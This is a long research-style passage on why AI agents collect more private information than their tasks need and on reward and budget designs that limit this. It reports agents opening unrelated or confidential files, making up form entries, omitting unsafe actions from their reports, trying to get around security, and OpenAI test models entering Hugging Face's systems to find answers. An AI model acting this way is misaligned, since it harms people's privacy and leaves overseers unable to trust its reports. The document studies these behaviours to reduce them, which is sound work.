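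There is good evidence that monitoring changes what people do. *Renegotiating autonomy and safety* (Detels, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 older adults for more than a year after they received smart mattresses, smoke detectors and other sensors. Within eight months, some had unplugged their mattresses because false alarms were waking their children. Others cooked on a lower heat or moved the smoke detector away from the kitchen. One kept using the mattress so the children would "feel more at ease".

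These changes make the data harder to interpret. A quiet night on record might mean that the resident slept well or that the mattress was unplugged. The study covered a single housing complex, so it can't show how common such behavior is, but it does show that increased monitoring can reduce what an agent learns and make the resident less safe.

### Four hard cases

The care robot hears a thud behind the closed bathroom door. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the resident has fallen, that ignoring a fall means a loss of 100, and that calling a nurse means a loss of 2 but always gets help in time. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 10, so the robot should call even if it can't look. Using the camera would only prevent unnecessary calls, which reduces the expected loss by 1.8.

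Knocking provides most of that benefit. If a resident who is fine answers 90% of the time and one who has fallen never does, knocking first lowers the expected loss from 2 to 0.38. If no one answers, the camera is worth only another 0.95. The stakes are high, but the picture adds little because the robot can send for help without it.

The answer changes if no nurse is available and the robot has to call an ambulance at a cost of 40. After silence, the camera is then worth about 19, well above its cost of 4.5. Many residents would want the robot to look. The Swedish residents, who could choose whether staff saw a blurred or a clear picture, particularly valued their system for getting help after a fall. The best solution is for the home to make falls part of the robot's job and ask residents about the camera beforehand. A brief, blurred look seems defensible if a resident has never expressed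 a view, but if the resident has refused, the robot should call the ambulance without looking.

In the 1980s, American officials compared lists of welfare recipients with lists of federal employees to find people wrongly claiming benefits. Nissenbaum describes this as an early example of combining databases to learn something new. The practice alarmed Congress, which passed a law on it in 1988. A fraud auditor has a definite decision to make but can't ask suspects for permission without warning them, so the authorization has to come from elsewhere, such as a statute or a judge.

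The auditor can still be less intrusive by comparing only names and employment before opening anyone's full file. Harm to innocent people also matters. Suppose 10,000 of a million claimants are committing fraud, and the comparison correctly classifies 99% of both honest and dishonest claimants. It flags 9,900 people who are committing fraud and 9,900 who are not, so an auditor who treated every match as proof would be wrong in half of the cases.

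Unlike the older adults with smart mattresses, claimants who change their behavior because of an audit may be doing what the auditor wants. If people stop making false claims because they know about the checks, the audit has improved the behavior it observes.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports the conclusions of a workshop of 30 experts, warns that the logs needed to trace an agent's errors can themselves become a form of surveillance. For example, a medical agent's logs may contain intimate details about patients. Auditors therefore have to apply the five questions to the logs as well.

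An astronomer doing basic research on a distant galaxy may have no decision in view, so the observation has no value under the formula. That isn't a reason to stop, because the observation burdens nobody. The requirement that an answer should affect a decision matters when finding the answer burdens somebody.

Research on people does burden somebody. Article 5 of the EU's data protection regulation makes an exception for scientific research, treating it as compatible with the purpose for which an organization first collected the data. The exception requires safeguards, and data minimization still applies. An approved research question can therefore replace the decision in the test, but researchers still need an acceptable channel and should collect no more than the question requires. An agent shouldn't be able to avoid the test by labeling its own curiosity as research.

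Gathering information can become intrusive when public facts are combined into a profile. Nissenbaum (1998) argued that privacy also covers information from public places that is neither intimate nor sensitive. Ten shoppers who each glance at someone's cart on different days learn little, but a company that records all ten trips may learn a great deal. Target, for example, used purchase records to identify pregnant customers.

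Krause and Horvitz explain why such profiles become more dangerous as they grow. Suppose a care home has 64 residents and each harmless fact, such as whether somebody takes sugar, rules out half of those who remain. Each fact provides one bit of information. The first raises the chance of guessing who the person is from 1.6% to 3.1%, while the sixth raises it from 50% to 100%. A designer who measured the loss of privacy in bits would treat these two steps as equal.

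An agent has to apply the five questions to the conclusion it draws as well as to each fact, because every fact may pass separately. Target inferred which customers were pregnant to inform a decision about advertising, but it could have invited customers to sign up for baby offers instead. Buying vitamins doesn't authorize a shop to make that inference. Nissenbaum argues that an inference isn't acceptable just because a company can draw it, even from data it obtained legitimately.

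### Who can know the scope in advance?

One objection to narrowly limiting what information an agent may gather is that the limit might exclude a crucial fact, because nobody can say beforehand what the agent will need. A doctor may discover the cause of an illness by asking a question that seemed irrelevant, and an auditor doesn't know in advance which file contains the fraud.

The objection has some theoretical support. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) considers personal assistants that learn about their users over time. It uses a standard result from information theory to show that an assistant's actions can't reflect a user's situation more closely than its observations do. A better model can make fuller use of those observations, but it can't supply facts about the user that the assistant never observed.

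But Talebirad and colleagues also point out that observing more doesn't necessarily make an assistant more helpful, because the relevant facts depend on the task. They propose that users control what the assistant can observe and widen, narrow or withdraw its access as they see how well it performs. So far they have reported on only one person's use of a prototype over six months, which is too little to show that this works in general.

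Still, it suggests a good reply to the objection. The people in charge don't have to list every fact an agent may need, as long as they decide how its access can expand. The agent starts with the least intrusive source that might be enough, just as a doctor asks a few questions before ordering a scan. If that fails, the agent explains what else it wants to see, which decision depends on it and why its present sources won't do. Someone with the authority to refuse then decides.

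Asking for permission takes time, and people who receive too many requests may approve them without reading them. Whom the agent asks also matters. If the robot waits for the day nurse because it predicts that the day nurse will say yes, its request doesn't protect the resident.

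## What language-model agents collect beyond their tasks

Asking for wider access protects people only if agents actually ask. In tests published in 2026, language-model agents often took more information than their tasks needed without asking. Some requested a patient's entire record to report two test results. One went through a researcher's unrelated files to look for a document that didn't exist. The tests give a fairly good idea of how often this happens, but it is harder to tell whether rewarding agents for completing tasks causes it.

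### Taking more than the task needs

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured over-acquisition directly in *PrivacyPeek* by giving ten agents 1,182 routine tasks in 16 fields, including health care, finance and law. Every agent had the same eight working tools for looking up records, handling files and sending messages, and could take up to six steps. The records were fictional. Nobody tried to trick the agents, and each task had at least one way to complete it without collecting unnecessary private data.

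Before testing any agent, the researchers classed each available item as out of scope if an agent could complete the task correctly without it. In one task, the user asks for a scholarship report in a Word file, which contains everything the committee needs. A spreadsheet with the same name adds details of the student's psychiatric treatment. An agent can do the task without the spreadsheet, so taking in those details counts as over-acquisition.

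This rule is a strict form of data minimization because it also excludes anything an agent would use only to check its answer. Such an item can still have some value of information, as recounting did for the paperclip agent.

The researchers looked for seven kinds of over-acquisition:

| What the agent does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Opens an unrelated file with an ordinary name | Reads a staff roster while looking up a patient's medication | 217 |
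| Opens an unrelated file with a sensitive name | Reads a file of passwords while looking up a glucose level | 158 |
| Opens the same document in another format | Reads a loan spreadsheet when the user asked for the Word report | 145 |
| Reads outside the requested dates | Loads a patient's full history when the user asked for today's readings | 138 |
| Requests more fields than it needs | Gets a patient's home address along with two blood-test results | 218 |
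| Opens an unneeded file that carries a confidentiality warning | Reads a judge's private notes while reviewing a case file | 163 |
| Collects evidence for a sensitive inference | Reads a customer's purchases, including prenatal vitamins, when asked for a loyalty balance | 143 |

All ten agents took out-of-scope data in some cases.

| Model | Tasks completed | Cases with out-of-scope data |
|---|---|---|
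| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.5% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.8% | 27.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 80.0% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.5% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.3% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.5% | 6.8% |

Agents that completed more tasks tended to take more out-of-scope data. The rank correlation is 0.82, where 1 would mean that the agents rank in the same order on both measures. But there are only ten agents, and the correlation falls to 0.46 without the three that completed fewer than 75% of their tasks. GPT-5.1 also completed more tasks than the older GPT-4.1 while taking out-of-scope data less often, so a more capable agent doesn't always collect more.

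GPT-5.1 took out-of-scope data in 22.5% of the tasks it completed and, based on the published rates, in about 9% of the tasks it did not complete. Part of this difference may be because an agent that fails early has less chance to open anything.

A user who read only the agents' answers would miss most of this. In about two-thirds of the cases where Claude Sonnet 4 took out-of-scope data, its answer revealed none of the private facts the researchers checked for, but it usually revealed them when the researchers asked a follow-up question.

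The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI and Anthropic have each released several models since, so these rates may not hold for the agents people use now.

### When a form asks for something the user left out

In those tasks, the agents could get everything they needed from sources they had permission to use. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when they can't. For example, a user asks an agent to return a product and gives it a short summary of the purchase. The shop's web form requires a fact the summary leaves out, such as an order number. The agent could find it by looking through the user's account, which also holds payment details and other private records. It could instead leave the field blank or ask the user.

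In this study, the website operator is an adversary who designs the form and writes its help text, but can't change the agent's instructions or hide commands in the page. The help text suggests that extra details could reduce follow-up questions or make coordination easier. The researchers tested agents on job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical intake forms. They used three programs that let a language model operate a web browser, with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

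The average rate of unauthorized disclosure was about 37%. This rate measures how much of the sensitive material agents submitted, not how often they disclosed something, and counts only runs in which they completed the form correctly. It combines a score of 36.2% for the user's own information, which takes into account how sensitive the information was, and a score of 38.6% for information about other people, such as travel companions.

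These scores measure what agents disclosed, not what they collected, so Cheong and colleagues separately recorded how many of the sensitive sources each agent opened. Agents using a browser extension called DoBrowser opened 75% to 84% of these sources in three of the four scenarios.

When the researchers added the missing fact to the summary, agents completed 59% of the tasks instead of 41%, and the share they completed without any unauthorized disclosure rose from 10% to 31%. According to the paper's abstract, adding the fact cut disclosure by more than half. According to its introduction, leaving the fact out increased disclosure by more than half, which would be consistent with a cut of only about a third. For product returns, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 opened 2% of the sensitive sources when the summary was complete and 12% when it wasn't.

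Agents didn't always search for the missing fact. In the job application, which lacked an email address, three of the six models made one up in every run. They disclosed nothing private, but the form rejected their answers. In the travel booking, several models filled in only what the form required when a fact was missing, but paid more attention to the operator's suggestions and opened more private sources when the summary was complete.

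The suggestions alone could also lead to disclosure. When agents had all the ordinary task materials, switching from an honest return form to the manipulative one raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score from 2.6% to 91.9%. Three of the other models disclosed nothing with either form. With an honest website and a complete summary, agents completed 83.3% of all tasks, and none of their failures involved unauthorized disclosure.

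The researchers then tried two written instructions. The milder one said the summary should normally be enough and encouraged the agent to avoid sensitive sources. The stricter one listed which sources the agent could open and which fields it could submit, and told it to leave all other fields blank.

| Instruction | Tasks completed | Completed without unauthorized disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 10.3% |
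| Mild | 38.3% | 20.8% |
| Strict | 29.8% | 23.3% |

The paper elsewhere gives 52.8% as the completion rate without an instruction, so it is unclear how much the instructions reduced task completion. It also reports that disclosure persisted in 77% of completed tasks under the strict instruction, but these averages imply about 22%, compared with about 75% without an instruction. The 77% seems to be the share of all runs that either failed or involved disclosure.

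If so, the strict instruction prevented disclosure better than the paper suggests. It was less effective at keeping agents from collecting private information. In the medical scenario, it stopped all disclosure, but the agents still opened many of the private files.

A check at submission worked even better. A second language model compared each field with the user's summary and cleared any optional field containing information that wasn't in the summary. In a test with three models, this reduced the disclosure score from 32.4% to 1.2% for the user's information and from 43.9% to 1.4% for other people's. Task completion stayed at 65% because the check never changed required fields, but this also meant it missed some private details that GPT-5.4 had written in them. The check didn't reduce how much information the agent acquired, because the agent had already finished reading by then.

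### Searching after an ordinary error

An agent can run out of permitted sources even when no one is attacking it, because files go missing and web pages disappear. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, gave agents simple requests, such as summarizing a file or analyzing data at a web address, and deliberately introduced one ordinary error of this kind. Each agent combined a language model with a *harness*, the program that gives the model its tools and general instructions. The study covered nine models and five harnesses, though most runs used GPT-5.

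In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (64.9%), the agent did or planned at least one thing that the researchers rated as medium or high risk. The agents left about half of this behavior out of their final reports. Even when an agent had successfully carried out an unsafe action, it left the action out of its report 41% of the time.

These totals include false claims and attempts to get around security, as well as searches beyond the scope of the task. The evidence of such searches by GPT-5 is clearest when a local file was missing. In 72 such runs, the researchers recorded 53 instances of the agent reading unrelated local material, compared with 3 in 72 runs where a script failed because software was missing. The agents seem to have searched other files mainly when one could plausibly have contained what they needed.

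During a trial run, an agent using GPT-5.2 couldn't find a text file on a researcher's website, so it found the researcher's public code repositories and read every text file in them. One file contained a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for help with making a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and university administrators and campus security eventually became involved.

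The researchers counted 0.41 harmful steps per 1,000 in 406 runs without an error, compared with 66.8 per 1,000 in the runs with errors. This difference may be somewhat inflated, because the error-free group includes only runs in which the agent succeeded. But the requests were the same, so something about hitting an obstacle must account for most of the difference.

Whether a search goes too far is partly a matter of judgment, because a helpful colleague who couldn't find a file might also look at the one next to it. A language model did most of the classification in this study, and human experts agreed with 96.5% of its labels in a sample. A second language model's labels matched the first's 82% of the time on whether a run contained unsafe behavior.

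Among OpenAI's models, three kinds of out-of-scope search became steadily more common from GPT-4o through GPT-5.4. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, though nothing was missing in their tasks. A more capable model may be better at sticking to the right file when it is available, but search more inventively when the file is missing. Jha and colleagues caution that they had relatively few runs for models other than GPT-5.

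OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI models being tested entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers.

### Does rewarding success cause it?

Rewarding agents for completing tasks can implicitly reward them for gathering information. If searching widely sometimes finds a missing fact, training will strengthen that habit. A similar implicit reward makes the care robot switch on the bathroom camera.

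If the explanation is right, agents should search more when they lack something they need, and they mostly did when files were missing or summaries were incomplete. They should also search more when success matters more to them. Jha and colleagues ran a small test of this with Claude Opus 4.8, comparing normal runs with a mode in which the agent keeps working until it reaches its goal. Medium- and high-risk behaviors rose from 39 in 40 normal runs to 52 in 40 runs of the other mode, where the agent also made searches that it rarely or never made in normal runs.

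However, all these comparisons changed the agent's situation or instructions, not its training. They are good evidence that agents search in order to finish the task, but much weaker evidence that a reward during training taught them to. People also look around when a file is missing, and a model could have learned this habit by imitating human writing and code.

The harness also affects what an agent collects. When a web page was missing, the researchers recorded 83 instances of GPT-5 searching the web beyond its task in 120 runs with a harness called HAL Generalist Agent, and none in 120 runs with another, Claw Code. GPT-5 had the same training in both cases, so its training reward can't explain the difference. But GPT-5 read more unrelated local files with Claw Code than with any other harness, so Claw Code didn't make it more restrained in general.

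### Habit, ignorance and unclear instructions

An agent may collect more than it needs even when no fact is missing, so searching for a missing fact can't explain all over-acquisition. In Zhang and colleagues' blood-test example, the agent can name the two results it needs or use an asterisk to request every field. The asterisk is shorter and programmers often use it, so a model that learned from their code may use it out of habit.

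A reward for success would not discourage the habit of requesting a whole record when two fields would probably be enough. Suppose an agent earns 1 for completing the task and thinks there is a 1% chance that the two fields won't be enough. If it can ask only once, requesting the whole record raises its expected reward by 0.01, so it should do so unless the penalty for taking unnecessary data is more than 0.01. If it can ask again without losing any reward, requesting the whole record adds nothing to its expected reward. With no penalty for unnecessary data, the agent then has no reason to prefer either request and can simply follow its habit.

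A broad default explains extra fields better than extra files, because opening a second file takes a separate action. In the 163 cases with confidentiality warnings, the agent could see the warning in the file's name and description before opening the file, so the lack of a warning can't explain why it did. In one of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4 was checking a clinical trial's compliance status when it opened a confidential assessment and learned that a participant had wanted to withdraw and that someone had persuaded them to stay. The model may have assumed that it was free to read whatever its tools could reach.

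The researchers also checked whether agents behaved differently in the 44 cases where the private text itself contained a confidentiality label. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took out-of-scope data in 57% of the labeled cases and 48% of the rest, while GPT-5.1 did so about equally often in both groups. These figures are weak evidence of whether agents respect warnings, because an agent sees a label inside a text only after opening it.

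Unclear instructions are probably part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues tried adding a general instruction that told the agent to be aware of privacy and listed protected kinds of data, such as health and financial records. Over-acquisition fell by between 24% and 43% in the five models they tested:

| Model | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.2% | 36.5% |
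| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.4% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.6% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.6% | 6.9% |

More than half of the over-acquisition remained in every model despite the instruction, and the researchers conclude that instructions aren't enough. But the instruction they tested told the agent never to *expose* personal data without authorization. An agent could follow it and still read everything, as long as it didn't repeat what it had read. The test therefore doesn't show how agents would respond to an instruction to collect less.

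The strict instruction in the web-form study specified which sources the agents could open, but they still opened others. Unclear instructions therefore don't fully explain this behavior, at least when an agent needs a fact that it can't get from the permitted sources.

When something is missing, agents probably search too widely mainly because they are trying to finish the task. They also take too much when nothing is missing, and the main reason is probably that doing so is easy and has no downside for them. A reward that counts only success could contribute to both behaviors, but the evidence so far doesn't show how much.

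### What happens when the reward changes

The way to find out is to train agents with different rewards. Several studies have done this and measured what the agents *share*.

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study on this topic. Its agents answer questions by combining a company's private documents, which they have permission to read, with public web searches. An outsider who sees only the searches tries to work out what the documents say. For example, an agent might search twice for a shop's traffic growth in 2020, then search for something else that involves the figure 15%. Each search looks harmless on its own, but together they suggest that the shop's traffic grew by 15%.

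Training agents only to answer correctly made these leaks worse. The researchers then used a reward that also penalized agents for information their searches gave away. With this reward, a four-billion-parameter model went from answering 48.7% of the questions correctly to 58.1%, while the share of runs with a leak fell from 34.0% to 6.5%. This is evidence that rewarding success alone can worsen a privacy problem, and that a different reward can reduce it without lowering accuracy. But the agents had permission to read every document, so the study doesn't show whether the reward also makes agents read documents they shouldn't.

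*PrivMeSA* (2026) describes a medical system in which a local model can consult a remote one about a patient. In a short training run, removing the privacy terms from the reward changed the details the local model sent but not how often it asked for a consultation, which was in 97% of cases either way. Accuracy was also almost the same, at 0.499 without the privacy terms and 0.502 with them.

The form of a privacy penalty can also affect how an agent behaves. *Privacy-R1* (2025) compares a penalty proportional to the amount leaked with one proportional to the square of that amount. Average performance was similar, but the agent with the first penalty was "far more reckless". *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (2026), however, reports that a system rewarded only for privacy learns to withhold information it should share.

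Rewarding results doesn't reliably make agents gather more information. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to complete tasks by asking for the information they needed, and rewarded them only for the final result. In one task, the agent interviews a simulated patient before answering a medical question. The agents' rewards rose during training, but their questions didn't become more informative and sometimes became less so.

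Zou and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on the patient's answers by replacing each one with "Unknown". This lowered the agent's score from 41.25 to 30.50 before training and from 61.00 to 55.50 after training, so the agent had improved while relying less on the answers. They explain that an agent that uses answers poorly gains little from asking a good question, so training does little to reinforce asking good questions.

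That is a serious problem for the simple claim that rewarding success makes agents collect too much, but it doesn't refute it. The researchers measured *useful* questions, and an agent could ask fewer of those while also reading more files it doesn't need.

OpenAI reports that attempts to find hidden files and test the limits of tools became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model involved in the July case. Training then reinforced this behavior, which OpenAI says "may have contributed" to what the model did later. This fits the reward explanation well. But OpenAI doesn't describe an otherwise matching run with a different reward, so the behavior might have increased for another reason, such as the model becoming more capable.

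### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would start with one model and make several copies of it. Apart from an untrained copy for comparison, all of them would get the same amount of training with the same tools. Only the rewards, or the way the copies got their information, would differ:

| Copy | Training |
|---|---|
| Untrained | None beyond the original model |
| Searching | Reward for completing tasks that require it to find information |
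| Supplied | The same reward and tasks, but with the necessary information in the request |
| Bonus | The same as the searching copy, plus a reward for information gain |
| Penalty | The same as the searching copy, minus a penalty for each out-of-scope item |

The supplied copy is the most important control because it gets the same reward for success as the searching copy but can succeed without searching. If the searching copy later takes more out-of-scope data than the supplied copy, the cause is that searching helped it earn reward, not just more training or a stronger drive to finish tasks. The bonus copy would show whether an explicit reward for information makes the problem worse.

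The researchers would then give all the copies new tasks, with the necessary scope fixed in advance, and count what each one read from the records of its tool use. The tasks would come in different versions. A database might return either a whole record or just the named fields by default, a written rule might or might not say what the agent can open, and a necessary fact might be present or missing. Each explanation predicts something different:

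| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The training reward | The searching copy takes more than the supplied copy, even with narrow defaults and a clear rule |
| Broad default queries | All copies take much less when the database returns only the named fields |
| Unclear instructions | A clear rule removes most of the over-acquisition in every copy |
| Ignorance of norms | The copies that take too much also can't say which items are out of scope |

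More than one of these explanations could be true, and the experiment would show how much each contributes. To test for ignorance, the researchers would ask each copy separately which items a task requires. If a copy answers correctly and then reads the other items anyway, ignorance doesn't explain the extra reading.

They would also need to train several copies with each reward, because training is partly random and two copies with the same reward might differ by five percentage points. The choice of test cases probably wouldn't explain a difference between 20% and 25%, which is almost three times its standard error with 1,182 cases.

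A small model would make the experiment affordable, but the result might not apply to larger ones. The smallest model in Zhang and colleagues' study took out-of-scope data in only 6.8% of cases and completed barely half of its tasks. A model that often fails to find the right file may be too poor at searching to search too much, however it is rewarded.

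## Designing rewards and limits for information gathering

Even without that experiment, designers can improve how agents gather information. They can change what earns a reward, limit which sources an agent may use, or move the decision to gather information to where people can check it.

### Rewarding only the certainty that matters

An agent that earns a reward for every bit of information may study a television with random channels before it looks for the person it has to find. The simplest remedy is to reward certainty about only one chosen feature of the world. Suppose the care robot keeps track of the resident's room, the lounge television and the storeroom door. The designer can add up the probabilities of all the states in which the resident is in the bedroom, do the same for the bathroom, and calculate the entropy of those two totals. If the robot is rewarded only for reducing this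 entropy, it earns nothing for watching the television.

This removes distractions, but seeking information about the named feature can still lead to unwanted behavior. The robot was unsure only about which room the resident was in, both when it filmed the bathroom with no medicine due and when it locked the bedroom door.

Curtis and colleagues let the task determine which uncertainty matters. Their program samples possible states from the agent's belief and finds the best plan for each one, as if the agent knew that state was the real one. It then tries every plan in every state. If each plan earns the same reward in all the states, the agent already knows enough. The measure is

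task-relevant uncertainty = E over s₁ [ Var over s₂ of V(best plan for s₁, carried out in s₂) ]

where s₁ and s₂ are both drawn from the belief and V is the expected reward. The agent earns a bonus for lowering this number.

The care robot has two plans, and each earns 10 in one room and 0 in the other. If p is the probability of the bedroom, the measure is 100 × p × (1 − p), which is 16 at the start. Listening lowers it to 7.5 on average, and using the camera lowers it to zero. When no medicine is due, both plans earn the same in both rooms, so the measure is already zero and using the camera earns no bonus, whereas an entropy bonus would still reward it for reducing uncertainty about the room.

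In one simulation, a robot unsure of its position had to reach a vertical strip. It could use one wall to work out its vertical position and another to work out its horizontal position, but it needed only the horizontal one. The robot with an entropy bonus reduced its uncertainty about both before going to the strip and scored 1.26, while the robot with the task-relevant bonus reduced only its horizontal uncertainty and scored 3.55.

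The measure still differs from the value of information. If the resident is in the bedroom 95% of the time, listening once changes no decision, yet it lowers the measure from 4.75 to about 3.55. The size of the bonus also matters. Curtis and colleagues multiply the bonus by 10 because it shrinks once the agent has learned what it needs. With that weight, the care robot would use the camera on every delivery, even after a bedroom sound, when the bonus would be about 26 and the penalty 0.5.

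The method also assumes that the uncertain facts don't change during the task, which would be false if a resident were walking around. It further assumes that gathering information does no permanent damage, unlike Curtis and colleagues' example of dropping a vase to see whether it is made of glass.

### Budgets for sensing

A relevant source can still be an intrusive one, so designers may also want to limit how often an agent uses it. A *constrained POMDP* keeps the two concerns apart by giving each action a cost C as well as a reward R. The agent looks for the policy that maximizes

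E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ B

where B is the budget.

Suppose the care home allows the robot to use the bathroom camera on 10% of deliveries on average. The robot's best policy is to listen every time and, after a bathroom sound, switch the camera on at random 38% of the time. It earns 9.26 per delivery instead of 9.67 and films the resident on 7% of deliveries instead of 18%.

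The budget works like an extra penalty that adjusts itself. Here it has the same effect as penalizing the robot another 2.58 per camera use, so that looking and not looking yield the same expected reward. If someone doubles the reward for a delivery, the equivalent penalty rises to 5.65 and camera use stays at 10%.

However, a limit on the average does not control how the burden is shared. In a home with many residents, the robot could use its whole allowance on the one who is hardest to find. Each resident would need a separate limit, which would have to be zero for anyone who has refused the camera.

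A designer can also set a limit for each moment. Ghasemi and Topcu (2019), in *Online Active Perception for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Limited Budget*, studied agents that discover their extra sources only while running, such as a robot that can ask passing drones where it is. If source i costs cᵢ, the sources the agent picks at time t must satisfy

Σ cᵢ ≤ c̄ₜ

Like the planner for the shopping-mall cameras, the agent adds one source at a time. From the sources that still fit the budget, it picks the one that should remove the most entropy per unit of budget used, then checks whether any single source would have done better alone. Ghasemi and Topcu prove that this method achieves at least 1 − 1/√e, or about 39%, of the largest information gain the budget allows, as long as the sources' errors are independent.

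That agent still ranks sources by bits of information, so it could choose the pressure mat over the more useful microphone. The paper's costs are things like power and communication, so a designer who wanted the budget to protect residents would have to add costs for intrusion.

### A bonus that cancels itself out

Designers often add an information bonus because an agent with a distant reward learns slowly or can't plan far enough ahead. *Potential-based shaping* keeps some of that help without changing which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999 for agents that can see the state. The designer assigns each state a number called its potential, and each step earns

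F = γ × next potential − present potential

The agent earns a bonus for moving to a state with higher potential and loses it by moving back. According to *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), Ng and colleagues showed that this form of bonus is necessary and sufficient for preserving the best policies.

*Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022), which studies how to find the source of a smell, carries the method over to POMDPs by giving the potential to the belief instead of the state. If the potential is negative entropy, the bonus is

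F = γ(−H(b′)) − (−H(b)) = H(b) − γH(b′)

As with the undiscounted falls in entropy, the terms in between cancel when we add up the steps:

Σₜ γᵗ [H(bₜ) − γH(bₜ₊₁)] = H(b₀) − γᵀH(b_T)

The sum runs over the first T steps. Entropy has a fixed maximum, so if γ is below 1 and the task never ends, the last term shrinks to zero as T grows. The total is then H(b₀) for every policy, so adding it doesn't change which policy is best.

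Suppose γ is 0.9 and the resident is asleep. A robot that looks immediately earns 0.72 in the first step and nothing afterwards. A robot that never looks earns 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.072 at every step, which also adds up to 0.72 after discounting.

The same argument works from any later belief. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the result for ordinary shaping, which lowers the value of each action by the potential of the current state. That amount is the same for every action, so their ranking doesn't change.

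Tasks that end need more care. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) states the guarantee for tasks that go on forever or have an *absorbing state*, which the agent enters once and never leaves. If training stops at step T, the leftover term −γᵀH(b_T) rewards the agent for being certain at the end. The designer can fix this by setting the final potential to zero, so that the last step compensates the agent for whatever uncertainty remains.

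Paying an agent for remaining uncertainty sounds perverse, but it makes the totals equal. Take a single episode with no medicine due, no discounting and a bonus of 2 per bit:

| | Bonus for looking | Final payment | Camera penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the camera | 1.44 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.94 |
| Leave it off | 0 | 1.44 | 0 | 1.44 |

Without the final payment, the robot that leaves the camera off would get nothing, so it would do better to look.

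Locking the door or disturbing the resident can't raise the shaping total either. But the bonus doesn't penalize invading the resident's privacy. When the robot has medicine to deliver, its best policy is the same as without the bonus, so it still films the resident on 18% of deliveries. Like the reward for the overall fall in entropy, shaping is also no use for surveillance by itself.

The guarantee covers only the best policy. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* notes that agents with and without shaping behave differently while learning. An agent that stops training early, or plans only a step or two ahead, may still gather more information than its task requires.

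Curiosity bonuses are harder to convert to potential-based form because they depend on what the agent has already seen. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) offers a way to do it. Another method gradually shrinks the bonus to zero during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reports that an earlier general conversion still changed the best policy, so designers should check that a bonus has the required form.

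### Removing the reason to interfere

Shaping keeps an information bonus from changing which policy is best, but the delivery reward alone still gives the care robot a small reason to lock the bedroom door. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a remedy for rewards that an agent can raise by influencing something it shouldn't. They call such a thing *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately, as with a person's political beliefs.

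The designer doesn't reward or penalize changes to the delicate part of the world. Instead, the training calculation ignores any benefit the agent gets by way of those changes. If Z is the delicate part, an action a earns

U(a, with Z as it would have been under a default action)

In a causal influence diagram, this removes the paths from the decision to Z. The agent then has no instrumental control incentive on Z, because changing Z can't raise the calculated reward.

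If the resident's movements are delicate, the designer evaluates each plan as if the resident had moved around as usual. Locking the door and going straight to the bedroom earns 10, but the calculation gives it 8, because the resident would normally be in the bathroom 20% of the time. Listening and looking earns 9.67, so the robot leaves the door unlocked. If the robot is rewarded for certainty, the designer would also have to calculate its belief as if the door were unlocked.

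Farquhar and colleagues tested a path-specific objective on a simulated agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent earns 1 for taking the long way and 10 for taking the short way, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. The agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way, because its objective is calculated as if the person were still on the path. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short way, so it still adapts to events it had no reason to cause.

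They also simulated a system recommending articles to ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever it showed them. The new objective slowed but didn't stop this drift in preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

That second result shows the method's main weakness. The method is safe only if the delicate part can withstand the side effects of actions that aren't aimed at it. Farquhar and colleagues call this property *stability* and say it is hard to prove. A resident's privacy is not stable in this sense, since filming alone violates it.

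The designer also needs a causal graph and a sensible default, and must decide what counts as delicate. Freezing the resident's location, for instance, would make the robot plan as if people never moved. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone generally can't reveal the effects the method needs, so designers have to simulate them or make further assumptions.

### Answering without acting

Another approach is to build an AI that answers questions and has no reason to gather information. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a design, called *Scientist AI*. One part generates theories to explain data, and another uses them to estimate how probable an answer is. Neither part pursues a goal in the world. The paper suggests that people could use the system's predictions to design experiments, instead of using reinforcement learning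 to train an agent to do science.

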